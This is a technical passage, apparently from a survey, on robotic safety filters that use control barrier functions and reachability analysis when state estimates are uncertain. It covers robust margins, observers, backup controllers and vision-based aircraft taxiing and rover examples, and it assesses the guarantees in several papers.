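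### Hidden variables and missing solutions

The assumption that every image determines the state rules out variables that the images don't reveal, such as the pan's temperature. If two states produce the same image, an estimator that uses only that image returns the same estimate for both. For at least one of them, its error is at least half the distance between the two states, however many images the engineers collect.

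This undermines the data rule but not the barrier condition, whose proof uses only the error bound, not the inverse map. An engineer can still use the condition if they can bound the error another way, for example by combining measurements over time, as the quadrotor in the next section does.

Large errors cause a different problem. There may be no input that satisfies the condition, as in the one-variable example from Tan and colleagues. At the estimate, a is exactly zero, so in the measurement-robust condition an input only increases the margin subtracted for error. The fixed part of that margin is about 0.28, while b is only about 0.2, so no input satisfies the condition, even though u = 2 is safe.

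### Margins without a bound fixed in advance

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out that a system can have an ordinary barrier function and no measurement-robust one. They propose a different condition:

a(x̂)·u + b(x̂) ≥ γ₁‖a(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖a(x̂)‖².

The designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂, and the condition contains no error bound. A function h that allows a controller to satisfy this condition is a *robust control barrier function*. If the input has no limits, every ordinary barrier function qualifies, because both margins are zero where a is zero, and a large enough input can offset them everywhere else.

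The safety argument treats an error in the state estimate as a disturbance of the motors. A controller k that receives x̂ instead of x applies the input k(x̂) instead of k(x). If these inputs differ by at most w, the error lowers the rate of change of h by at most ‖a‖w. As long as w is no greater than γ₁, the first margin offsets this reduction and the system stays in its original safe set. If w is greater, the system may leave that set, but h cannot fall below −(w − γ₁)²/(4γ₂α). The guarantee weakens gradually as the error grows, until the error reaches a second, larger limit.

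However, engineers cannot tell from the condition alone which errors it covers, because that depends on how sharply the controller's output changes with the estimate. Large margins can make the output change more sharply, so raising γ₁ and γ₂ too far can reduce the error that the filter tolerates. Engineers still need an error bound to know whether the system will stay in its original safe set.

In a simulated corridor, a robot with an ordinary filter became unsafe at an error of only 0.1. With both margins set to 2, the robot stayed close to the middle and hardly followed its path, although the error was no larger. Nanayakkara and colleagues also simulated a Segway, without images, and gave it estimates that were always further inside the safe set than the true state. At an error of 0.2, the Segway stayed safe with margins of 1 but not with the ordinary filter.

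In *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty*, Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2025) adjust the margins while the robot is moving. At each step, their filter samples states within the current error bound and calculates how much the controller's output would vary among them. It then picks the margins that minimize how far the robot could stray outside the safe set. The calculation uses an error bound again, but the bound can now change from moment to moment.

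In a test of the filter, a tracked robot had to drive around two obstacles on a raised concrete platform. The robot estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and its software supplied a 95 percent confidence region as the error bound. With both margins at zero, the robot drove off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. Margins that depended only on the value of h had worked in simulation, but they led to a safety violation on the real robot, where the error varied over time. Fixed margins kept the robot safe but made it deviate from its reference path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adaptive version.

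The experiment used a real camera and real drift, which makes it stronger evidence than the Segway simulations. However, the formal guarantee is weaker than the experimental result, because a 95 percent region sometimes fails to contain the true state, and a finite sample may miss the state at which the controller's output differs most.

### Checking the whole error set

Tan and colleagues return to the original worst-case condition and drop the Lipschitz constants. Each state in the consistent set gives a pair of values (a, b). The filter needs a single input u that makes a·u + b non-negative for every pair. Since the set contains infinitely many states, u must satisfy infinitely many inequalities.

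Their solution uses the fact that if u satisfies the inequality for several pairs, it also satisfies it for any weighted average of them. The filter can therefore replace the set of pairs with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains it, without excluding any safe input. If this shape is a polygon, finding the worst pair for a given u means minimising a·u + b over the polygon, which is a linear program. Every such program has a *dual*, a maximisation problem with the same optimal value, so the minimum is non-negative exactly when the dual has a solution with a non-negative value. Instead of checking every pair, the filter can look for an input together with one such dual solution, which is again a quadratic program. For an ellipsoid, the same reasoning leads to a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that is harder to solve.

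In practice, the convex hull is rarely an exact polygon or ellipsoid, so engineers have to enclose it in one, and a looser fit makes the filter more cautious. With a close fit, the method would require the braking car to slow at little more than 4.25 m/s², instead of 6.7 m/s².

In one simulation, Tan and colleagues enclosed the set with 16 straight lines. The measurement-robust condition had no solution for errors above 0.1, whereas the duality filter kept the system safe from ten starting points at every error level they tried. For a Segway model, they fitted an ellipsoid around 1,000 sampled states, and the robot stayed in the safe set at each error level. But an ellipsoid fitted to samples may miss part of the set it is meant to enclose, and the sampled Lipschitz constants left the same kind of gap in 2020.

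In *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty*, Nayanakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2026) simulated the duality filter on a system with two state variables, each uncertain by 0.5. From several starting points, the filter led the system into a region where no input was safe for every consistent state. The measurement-robust condition would not help, because no valid measurement-robust barrier function exists at this error level.

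The problem arises where a changes sign, because some of the consistent states may require a positive input and others a negative one. The car in fog had the same problem, since either lane might have been blocked. If a has the same sign throughout the safe set, as it does for braking, a large enough input in one direction always works. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore add a second barrier function that keeps the system where a is positive. This function needs a safe input of its own, which may require a third barrier function, and so on. In their example, the chain ends with the second function because the input always affects it in the same direction. The construction applies only to systems with a single, unlimited input and a chain that ends. It also keeps the system out of the part of the safe set where a is negative.

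### A learned margin

A robot that meets an obstacle head-on faces this ambiguity too, since it can pass on either side. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) found that the duality filter made a simulated robot slow to get around an obstacle, and that in some runs the robot didn't reach its goal in the time available. They propose two alternatives to the filter.

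One method takes the worst case of b over the consistent set but evaluates a only at the estimate, so the robot commits to the side that the estimate favours. This guarantees safety only if a further check on the chosen input shows that the uncertainty in a cannot overturn the result. The other method replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network that computes a margin from the estimate and the error bound. The network first learns to reproduce the worst-case margins, then trains on simulated runs with penalties for bringing the true state too close to the obstacle, departing from the proposed action and using large margins. The resulting margin is less cautious but has no formal guarantee.

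The table gives results for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that had to fly around an obstacle. The quadrotor made 1,000 flights with each filter at an error level of 0.3.

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margins of 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margins of 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
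| Margins adapted online | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Duality method | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case of b only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned margin | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The adapted margins did much better at smaller errors, with no unsafe flights at an error level of 0.1 and, in a simpler simulation, no collisions at levels up to 0.2. Beyond some error level, they guarantee only that the system stays within an enlarged version of the safe set, which can overlap the obstacle.

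The duality method was as safe as the learned margin but slower. At 45 milliseconds per step, it could make only about 22 decisions a second, which is slow for a quadrotor. After a thousand flights without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. The flights are also weak evidence of safety under unusually harmful errors, because Rober and colleagues drew the errors at random.

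Rober and colleagues then tested the learned margin on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which had to walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of its position. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18 percent, and the researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the learned margin and in seven of ten with an ordinary filter. If the two filters were equally safe, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary one by chance about one time in ten. The researchers had measured the drift beforehand and set the error bound to cover both the drift and the error they added, so the experiment tested the filter with a bound already known to be large enough.

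## A quadrotor with an observer of proven accuracy

A single image of the Segway does not show how fast it is tipping, but an observer with a model of how the system moves can estimate speeds from a series of measurements. Agrawal and Panagou (2022) show in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions* how to derive a bound on the estimation error from such a model. They tested the resulting safety filter on a small quadrotor, a drone with four rotors.

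### What a series of measurements can reveal

No model helps if two states x₁ and x₂ produce the same measurements under the same inputs. The estimator then returns the same estimate x̂ for both, and by the triangle inequality

‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖x₁ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x₂‖.

At least one of the two errors on the right is therefore at least half the distance between the states. This *half-distance limit* extends the limit for single images of the Segway to estimators that use the whole history of measurements.

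A system is *observable* if no two different states produce the same measurements over time under the same inputs. A drone that measures only its position is observable, because two drones in the same place with different speeds soon give different readings. A drone that measures only its speed is not observable, because two starting points 10 m apart give the same readings forever, so any estimator is wrong by at least 5 m for one of them.

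Even in an observable system, noise can make different states produce the same readings. If a position sensor can be off by 5 cm in either direction, two drones hovering 10 cm apart can give identical readings indefinitely, so no estimator can guarantee an error below 5 cm.

A safety filter can sometimes work even when the state is not fully observable. Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, point out that for linear systems the barrier condition depends only on certain combinations of the state variables. In their example, an aircraft must keep its sideslip, the angle between its nose and its direction of travel, within 0.25 degrees. They chose measurements that do not reveal one pattern of motion. Its contribution to the sideslip decays as e^(−1.39t), so the contribution's rate of change plus 1.39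 times its value is always zero. The hidden motion therefore cancels out of a barrier condition built on the sideslip's rate of change plus 1.39 times the sideslip.

In a simulation, filtering kept the sideslip within the limit under commands that would otherwise have pushed it to about 1.45 degrees. The method works only if the hidden part decays on its own. The aircraft must also start in the safe set, which these measurements cannot fully confirm, and the model must be exact.

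### An error bound from a model

An observer runs a copy of the model alongside the real system and uses the measurements to correct it. Suppose a drone moves along a line at a commanded speed u, plus an unknown drift w of at most W. A sensor measures its position x with an error n of at most N, so the reading is y = x + n. The observer updates its estimate at the rate

u + L(y − x̂),

where the gain L determines how strongly it reacts to each reading. Subtracting this from the drone's true speed, u + w, gives the rate of change of the error e = x − x̂:

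ė = −Le + w − Ln.

If the initial error is at most E, the worst drift and noise lead to the bound

|e(t)| ≤ E·e^(−Lt) + (N + W/L)(1 − e^(−Lt)).

The table shows this bound for an initial error of up to 1 m, noise of up to 5 cm and a gain of 2 per second.

| Time | Error bound without drift | Error bound with drift up to 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 s | 0.18 m | 0.22 m |
| 2 s | 0.07 m | 0.12 m |
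| 3 s | 0.05 m | 0.10 m |

The initial error fades, leaving an error floor of N + W/L. A higher gain L reduces the drift term W/L, but the 5 cm noise term N remains, as the half-distance limit requires.

In this example, a single reading would have given the position to within 5 cm. Observers become necessary when the sensors don't measure the whole state. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar bound for linear systems without drift and applies it to a vehicle that measures its position but not its speed. With the paper's settings, the bound on the combined error in position and speed starts at 0.2 and settles at about 0.04, twice the largest sensor error.

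Agrawal and Panagou define two kinds of observer. For an *input-to-state stable observer*, the error is at most

M(t) = β(δ, t) + η(w̄),

where δ is the largest possible initial error and w̄ is the larger of the limits on disturbance and noise. The first term fades to zero over time, and the second is a floor that rises with w̄. The observer in the table is of this kind.

If the initial state was in a known set, a *bounded-error observer* only has to supply, at every moment, a set that contains the true state. This set can have any shape and may grow or shrink. Every input-to-state stable observer qualifies, with a ball of radius M(t) as its set.

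For their simulated quadrotor, Agrawal and Panagou use a version of the extended Kalman filter, a common observer that approximates the model by a linear one around the current estimate. Its consistent set is an ellipsoid. A scale factor r for the ellipsoid follows the equation

ṙ = −θr + c,

where θ is a design constant and c combines the effects of the largest disturbance and noise. If c is constant, r shrinks towards a floor of c/θ, much like the error bound in the table. The bound requires a matrix that the filter computes during the flight to stay within fixed limits.

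A neural network can also serve as the observer if engineers can bound its error. *Observer-based Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Systems* (Wang and Xu, 2021) uses an existing bound for networks of a particular form that convert a measurement into a state. The bound is three times the largest training error, plus twice the most that the true state can change between a measurement and the nearest training example, plus twice the corresponding change for the linear part of the network. If each of these three quantities is 2 cm, the bound is 14 cm. The network uses only the current measurement, so that measurement must be enough to determine the state, and the bound does not shrink over time.

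### Tightening the barrier

Agrawal and Panagou use the first kind of observer to keep the estimate far enough inside the safe set that the true state must be inside as well. If h has the Lipschitz constant γ, its value at the true state is at least

H = h(x̂) − γM(t).

The filter keeps H non-negative by requiring

ḣ(x̂) ≥ −αH + γṀ(t),

where ḣ(x̂) is the rate at which h changes as the estimate moves. The filter can calculate this rate exactly, because the estimate follows the observer's own equations. Disturbances and noise therefore affect the condition only through the error bound M and the readings themselves. Since M never increases, Ṁ is zero or negative, and an observer that converges faster makes the condition easier to satisfy.

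Suppose the drone in the table has no drift and estimates that it is 0.5 m from a wall. With h equal to the distance, H is −0.5 m at the start, so the filter cannot guarantee safety. If the estimate is still 0.5 m after two seconds, H is 0.43 m.

Agrawal and Panagou add that applying the ordinary barrier condition to the estimate is enough if M shrinks at a rate of at least αM and H is non-negative at the start. The filter then doesn't need M during the run. But with noise, M stops shrinking when it reaches its floor, so this shortcut is valid for only about 1.5 seconds for the drone with α = 1 per second.

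With a bounded-error observer, the filter uses the lowest value of b in the consistent set and the least favourable effect of each input, which leads to a quadratic program. Taking these worst cases separately can make the filter too cautious, as in the example from Tan and colleagues. The method also requires the uncertainty to be small enough that the direction in which each input improves safety is known. Agrawal and Panagou found that either of their two methods can be the more cautious, depending on the starting point and the observer's speed.

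### When an observer and a controller fail together

Engineers often design a controller for the true state and then run it on an observer's estimate. Agrawal and Panagou show that this can be unsafe even without noise or disturbances. They simulated a vehicle that moves along a line, measures only its position, and must not pass a certain point. The barrier filter is safe when given the true state, and the observer's error shrinks to zero, but the vehicle passed the point when the filter used the estimate.

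The filter's guarantee assumes that there is no estimation error, but the observer guarantees only that the error shrinks over time, so a collision can happen before the error is small enough. Suppose the filter limits the vehicle's speed towards a wall to 1 m/s per metre of remaining distance. The vehicle is 10 cm away, and its estimated speed is 0.1 m/s, which is at the limit, but its true speed is 0.6 m/s. Even with an exactly known position, an estimated speed held at the limit and a speed error that decays as e^(−2t), the vehicle hits the wall after 0.22 seconds, when the speed error has fallen by only 36 percent. Both tightened filters would rule out this starting point, because the consistent set includes speeds that are too high.

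The controller's choices can also affect how well the observer works. For example, a drone that measures only its distance from a beacon cannot tell the beacon's direction while hovering. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Safe and Stable Control of Control-Affine Systems*, designed a controller whose inputs meet the safety condition and also make the observer converge faster. In two simulations, one of a wheeled robot following a path, the estimates became more accurate and the controller still met the safety requirements. Their error bound assumes noiseless measurements and a sufficiently small initial error, but the theorem does not specify how small.

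### The quadrotor tests

Agrawal and Panagou first simulated a 1 kg quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to fly around a circular obstacle. Its state consists of two position coordinates, the pitch angle and the rates at which all three change. The sensors measure the positions to within 5 cm and the pitch to within 5 degrees, but do not measure the rates. Unmodelled air forces can accelerate the quadrotor by up to 2 m/s². The quadrotor hit the obstacle when it used an ordinary barrier filter that treated the estimate as the true state, but avoided it when it used the bounded-error filter.

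They then flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a small research quadrotor, along a figure of eight that crossed a physical barrier 0.5 m from the origin. An external motion-capture system tracked the quadrotor, which also carried motion sensors and a barometer. A conventional controller proposed accelerations to follow the path, and a safety filter adjusted them. With the ordinary filter, the quadrotor slowed as it approached the barrier but still crashed into it. With the bounded-error filter, it stayed on the safe side of the barrier.

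The error bound used in the flight was weaker than the one in the theory because it was probabilistic. Agrawal and Panagou assumed that the true state lay within the Kalman filter's 99.8 percent confidence interval. They estimated the size of the disturbances from data recorded while the quadrotor hovered, although aerodynamic forces may be larger when it flies a figure of eight. The experiment shows that allowing for estimation error can prevent a real crash, but it does not confirm the deterministic guarantee.

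Like other safety filters, this one can wrap a deep policy, as long as small changes in the estimate do not make the policy's output jump. The proof still needs a model of the dynamics and firm limits on the disturbance and noise. If a vision network supplies the position measurements, the noise limit is the network's largest error. An observer can turn that limit into a bound on the error in the whole state estimate, including the speeds, but engineers have to establish the limit first.

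### Limited thrust

The quadratic programs in the 2022 paper assume that the motors can deliver any thrust. Real motors may be too weak for the input that the filter requires, as the brakes were in the car example. In April 2026, van Wijk and colleagues addressed this problem by extending an existing method, the *backup barrier*, to systems whose state can only be estimated.

Engineers choose a small set of states where staying safe is easy, such as those close to a steady hover. They design a backup controller that keeps the system in this set without exceeding the actuator limits. If the state is known, the filter can allow any state from which the backup controller would reach the set safely within a fixed time. It checks this by simulating the backup manoeuvre at every step. A safe input always exists in these states because the backup controller provides one.

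If the filter has only an estimate, the simulation starts from a slightly wrong state, and the difference from the true path may grow. The filter therefore surrounds the simulated path with a tube. Its radius at a time τ ahead is the current error bound multiplied by a growth factor. For a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu, this factor is the norm of the matrix e^(Aτ). For a nonlinear system, van Wijk and colleagues use the more cautious factor

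e^((L_f + L_g ū)τ),

where L_f and L_g limit how steeply the dynamics change with the state, and ū is the largest input. For a vehicle on a line, the tube becomes about 2.4 times as wide over two seconds with the linear formula and 7.4 times as wide with the general one.

If the whole tube is safe and ends in the backup set, the true state can get there safely. The filter selects the input closest to the proposed one from those that maintain this condition and stay within the actuator limits. If there is none, it switches to the backup controller. The proof for this version assumes that the backup manoeuvre follows the simulated plan, without using new measurements, until it reaches the backup set. A second version uses a tube that also accounts for corrections from new measurements.

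Both versions assume that the estimation error stays below a fixed limit in the backup set and that the backup controller can tolerate that error. Van Wijk and colleagues also leave out disturbances to the motion, so the guarantee does not cover a quadrotor in wind.

The method was tested only in simulation. A vehicle on a line had to stay within 2 units of the origin with inputs no larger than 2, and it did so despite an initial estimation error close to the limit of 0.2. The simulation omitted part of the rate of change of one safety margin to simplify the calculation, so it did not implement the theorem's condition exactly.

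In the second simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation rate below 0.1 rad/s with torques of at most 0.03 N·m about each axis. The proposed torques would have made it spin too fast. A standard backup filter, which treats the estimated state as the true state, let the rate exceed 0.1 rad/s, but the new filter kept it below.

The error bound in the spacecraft test is questionable. Van Wijk and colleagues assume that the bound falls from 0.02 to 0.003 rad/s, although the gyroscope's error can be as large as 0.01 rad/s. Without torque, a spacecraft rotating steadily about a principal axis at 0.05 rad/s could indefinitely give the same readings as one rotating at 0.07 rad/s, so by the half-distance limit no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.01 rad/s. The assumed bound held in the simulated run, but it does not follow from the noise limit.

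### Replacing the model with data

Engineers may not have a reliable model of the dynamics. Jahanshahi and Zamani's *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers for Partially-Observable Systems with Unknown Models* requires no equations for the system or the estimator. It looks for a function B of the estimate that is low in all starting states and high in the unsafe states, which are enlarged by the error bound. For every combination of estimate and measurement, some input must keep B from rising at the next step. The estimate then never enters the enlarged unsafe region, so the true state stays out of the original unsafe region.

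They check the condition on B by running the estimator for one step from many sampled combinations of estimate, measurement and input. Their example is a van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, with a neural network as the estimator. The sensor measures one of the system's two state variables. With 900 estimates, 30 measurements and 96 possible inputs, the method needs about 2.6 million one-step results.

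B has to satisfy the condition at the sampled points by a large enough margin that the condition also holds between them. The margin at the sampled points was 0.0936. Given the Lipschitz constants and the sample spacing, it could shrink by at most 0.0853 between samples, leaving at least 0.0083. In ten simulated runs of 500 steps each, the system never entered the unsafe region.

Jahanshahi and Zamani describe the result as a 100 percent guarantee, but it depends on quantities they estimated from data. If the true Lipschitz constant with respect to the estimate were 13 percent higher than their figure, the condition would no longer hold. They also determined the error bound of 0.134 empirically. The sensor noise can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the first measurement alone cannot guarantee such a small error. The estimator therefore has to start close to the true state.

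The method therefore doesn't need equations, but it still needs an error bound. It also becomes impractical for larger systems. If the 900 estimates form a 30 by 30 grid, a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need 30¹², or about 5 × 10¹⁷, estimates at the same resolution.

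## An aircraft taxiing by camera, and a rover driving in the dark

The filters in the last two sections change a controller's actions. Engineers may instead want to know whether an existing controller is safe, given how wrong its estimates can be. Lin and colleagues developed a method to check this and tried it in simulation on an aircraft that follows a runway's centreline using a camera on its wing, and on a lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse while its headlights are off. For each vehicle, they computed the unsafe set of a fixed controller, meaning all the states from which some sequence of estimation errors within the bound leads to failure.

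### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

The method uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the safety value function by working backwards in time. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives an overview of the technique.

Let V(x, t) be this worst-case margin to failure for the period from time t to a final time T. At time T only the present margin counts, so V(x, T) = ℓ(x). At any earlier time, the smallest margin occurs either now or later. Over a short step of length δ, this means

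V(x, t) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over w of V(x + δ·f(x, u, w), t + δ) },

where f is the rate at which the state changes. During the step, V changes by about δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f). The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V changes with each state variable. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and letting δ shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi equation for safety:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(x) − V } = 0, with H = max over u, min over w of ∇V·f(x, u, w).

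H is the *Hamiltonian*. At every state, at least one of the two terms in the first equation is zero. If ℓ(x) − V is zero, the system is as close to failure now as it will ever be. If ∂V/∂t + H is zero, V stays constant along the path that the best control and the worst disturbance produce.

The braking car from the first section satisfies this equation. Its value function was V = d − v²/10, which does not depend on time if the period is long enough for the car to stop. The distance d falls at rate v, and the speed falls at the braking rate u, so ∇V·f = −v + v·u/5. Full braking (u = 5) makes this expression zero, and ℓ − V = v²/10 is never negative.

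Most systems have no such formula, so a computer solves the equation on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three state variables needs a million points and one with six needs a trillion. This limits the method to systems with few variables.

### Why the controller has to be fixed

The Hamiltonian uses the best action for each state, which a controller can only take if it knows the state. Adding the estimation error to the disturbances does not remove the assumption that the state is known. A gust of wind appears in f because it pushes the aircraft, but an estimation error affects only the controller's choice of action. If engineers included the error e in the minimum alongside w, f would not depend on e, so the equation would give the same unsafe set as for perfect sensing. The car in fog, for example, would still count as safe at 20 m.

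Finding the best controller that has only an estimate is a different problem, which a later section on reachability over estimates takes up. Lin and colleagues avoid it by fixing the controller in advance. Let p be the camera, q the estimator and π the controller. The closed loop is then

ẋ = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), w).

The error now affects the motion, because a different estimate leads to a different action. The controller has no choices left to make, so the Hamiltonian contains only minima:

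H = min over w and e of ∇V·f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), w).

In this form, the estimation error is an ordinary disturbance, and existing software can solve the equation. A state in the resulting unsafe set may still be safe under a different controller.

There is no formula for the camera, so Lin and colleagues replace q(p(x), e) with x + e and let e take any value within a bound. They point out that this loses no generality, since a large enough bound covers every error the estimator makes. But the engineers can then use what they know about the images only to set the bound. The calculation also allows the error to jump instantly from one extreme to the other, which a real estimator might never do, so the unsafe set can be larger than necessary.

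### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft is a benchmark that several research groups share: a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that rolls down a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. Its state consists of its sideways distance p from the centreline, its position s along the runway and its heading θ relative to the centreline. These change according to

ṗ = v sin θ, ṡ = v cos θ, θ̇ = u.

A neural network estimates p and θ from each camera image. The steering law turns the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a turning rate:

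u = tan(a·p̂ + b·θ̂), with a = −0.013 radians per metre and b = −0.44.

The quantity in brackets is the steering angle. For each metre that the aircraft seems to be off the centreline, the controller steers back by about 0.74 degrees. The system fails when |p| reaches 10 m, the edge of the runway.

Let ē_p and ē_θ be the largest errors that the bound allows in the two estimates, and let β₁, β₂ and β₃ be the components of ∇V. Without other disturbances, the quantity to minimise is

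β₁v sin θ + β₂v cos θ + β₃ tan(a(p + e_p) + b(θ + e_θ)).

Only the last term contains the errors. The tangent rises with the steering angle, so if β₃ is positive, the worst errors make a·e_p and b·e_θ as negative as possible. If β₃ is negative, they make both as positive as possible. The following formulas cover both cases:

e_p = −sign(β₃a)·ē_p and e_θ = −sign(β₃b)·ē_θ.

(The paper prints "sin" instead of "sign", apparently by mistake, since the worst errors lie at the ends of their ranges.) Suppose the aircraft is close to the edge at p = −10 m. Turning towards positive headings brings it back, so β₃ is positive. Both gains are negative, so both worst errors are positive. The aircraft then seems to be closer to the centreline and heading back more directly than it really is, so the controller steers back too weakly.

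A rough calculation shows that only large, persistent errors can cause a failure. If both errors stay constant, the aircraft settles on a line parallel to the centreline, where the steering angle is zero. In the worst case, this line is ē_p + (b/a)·ē_θ from the centreline, and b/a is about 0.6 m per degree. Errors of 4 m and 10 degrees would then move the aircraft about 10 m, to the edge of the runway.

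Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from X-Plane and chose bounds with different levels of coverage on these images. They then solved the equation for a 20-second run on a grid of about a million states, which took at most two seconds for each level of coverage. An aircraft that started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, was safe up to a coverage of 0.9968.

At a coverage of 0.997, the original controller was no longer safe from this starting state, but controllers with some other values of a and b were safe. A very large heading gain b was unsafe, probably because, by the rough calculation, a larger b/a moves the aircraft further off the centreline for the same heading error. A very large position gain a was also unsafe, because the controller overcorrected when the position estimate was wrong. Engineers can use such a map to choose the gains before the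 aircraft moves.

In a test set of 10,000 images, coverages of 0.9968 and 0.997 would differ by only two images. The verdict on the original controller therefore depends on a few of the network's largest errors, which might not occur on a different set of test images.

### Coverage per image and per run

The figure of 0.9968 is the share of test images for which the error was within the bounds. It is not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway, because the safety calculation requires the error to stay within the bounds throughout the run. If a run contains n images and their errors are independent, the probability that all n errors are within the bounds is 0.9968ⁿ.

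The calculation by Lin and colleagues treats time as continuous, so it does not specify how many images the aircraft receives. Other studies of the same aircraft use different rates. Earlier work assumed one control update per second, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024). *GUARDIAN* (2026), which describes a safety filter for perception under attack, uses an interval of 0.1 seconds. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses 0.05 seconds.

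| Images per second | Images in 20 seconds | Probability that every error is within the bounds, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 94% |
| 10 | 200 | 53% |
| 20 | 400 | 28% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the number of images is unknown and their errors may not be independent. At ten images a second, the aircraft moves half a metre between images, so successive images look alike and their errors are probably related. In the extreme case, where the errors in a run are either all within the bounds or all outside them, the probability would be 99.68 percent at any image rate.

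When errors cluster, bad runs are rarer but more dangerous, because a single bad estimate hardly changes the aircraft's course, while persistent errors can push it to the edge of the pavement.

Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the bounds could fail in up to 64 percent of runs with 200 images. To guarantee that the bounds hold in 99 percent of such runs, the error could fall outside them in at most one image in 20,000. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about 60,000 independent test images with no errors outside the bounds.

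Coverage also depends on where and when the test images were taken. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022), the network's errors were unusually large when the aircraft was near the runway's edge and pointing away from the centreline, because little of the runway was then in the camera's view. An aircraft that is veering off the runway passes through these states, so the average over all test images may overstate the coverage when the aircraft is close to failure.

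Light has a large effect too. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, report that a taxiing network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. (Their network's accuracy is the share of correct answers among a few categories, so it is not comparable with the coverage figures above.)

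Watson and colleagues calculate the probability of failure over a whole run directly. They divide the possible states into a finite number and count how often the network produces each output in each state. Combined with the controller and the dynamics, these counts give the probability of moving from any state to any other in one step. These probabilities define a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Raising the table of probabilities to the power of n gives the chance of failure within n steps. Bright and dark conditions have separate chains, which engineers can join to represent a run in which the light changes.

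This method needs no error bound, but it assumes that successive errors are independent once the state and the lighting are known. A misleading stripe on the runway could cause the same error in image after image, and the chain would then underestimate the danger unless its states included the position along the runway.

Tools can prove that small changes to one image do not change a network's output much. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* that such a proof does not show what happens over many steps. They therefore search for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that causes a failure.

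All these figures apply only to conditions like those in the test data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a second probability to the safety guarantee. This is the probability that the original model of the errors still fits in a new environment, calculated from data collected there. If the model fits poorly, confidence in the guarantee falls.

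### A rover that can switch on its lights

The second vehicle is a rover whose error bound changes over time. It is based on NASA's *Endurance*, a concept for a rover that would travel long distances on the Moon, partly at night. The rover estimates its movement by comparing camera images, which works badly in the dark. Turning on its headlights solves this problem but uses a lot of energy.

Lin and colleagues assume that the error is zero while the lights are on. After t seconds in the dark, it can be up to 0.1t metres in each of the two position coordinates and 0.02t radians in heading. After five seconds, the position estimate can be off by up to half a metre in each coordinate and the heading estimate by nearly 6 degrees. The rover drives at 1 m/s and must avoid several round obstacles.

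Lin and colleagues tested two controllers. The first uses model predictive control, which plans a short path ahead at each step. Its actions are stored in a table, so a computer can look up every action the controller might take within the error bound. The second is a neural network trained to imitate the first. It accepts infinitely many inputs, and no computer can try them all, so they used α,β-CROWN, a program that calculates limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs.

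A tiny network shows how such a program works. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. Treating them separately gives a range of −1 to 2 for y. This is too wide, because the two terms depend on the same x.

A tighter calculation keeps track of x. In this range x + 1 is never negative, so the first term is exactly x + 1. The second term is at most (x + 1)/2, the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. It is also at least αx for any α between 0 and 1. Therefore

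(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ x + 1 − αx.

With α = 0, the upper limit is as high as 2, but with α = 1 it is 1. The lower limit is never below 0, so y lies between 0 and 1, which is its exact range. In a large network, the program makes many such choices and adjusts them to tighten the limits. It can also split the problem into smaller cases. The limits are always valid but may be wider than the true range.

For each state x, the program thus gives a lowest and a highest turning rate. Lin and colleagues let the worst case choose any turning rate u in between:

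H ≥ min over w, and over u between the two limits, of ∇V·f(x, u, w).

Using this lower value for H can only make V smaller, so it can enlarge the unsafe set but never cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe. Calculating the limits on a grid of 100 million combinations of state and time took about 30 minutes, and solving the equation took another 20 seconds.

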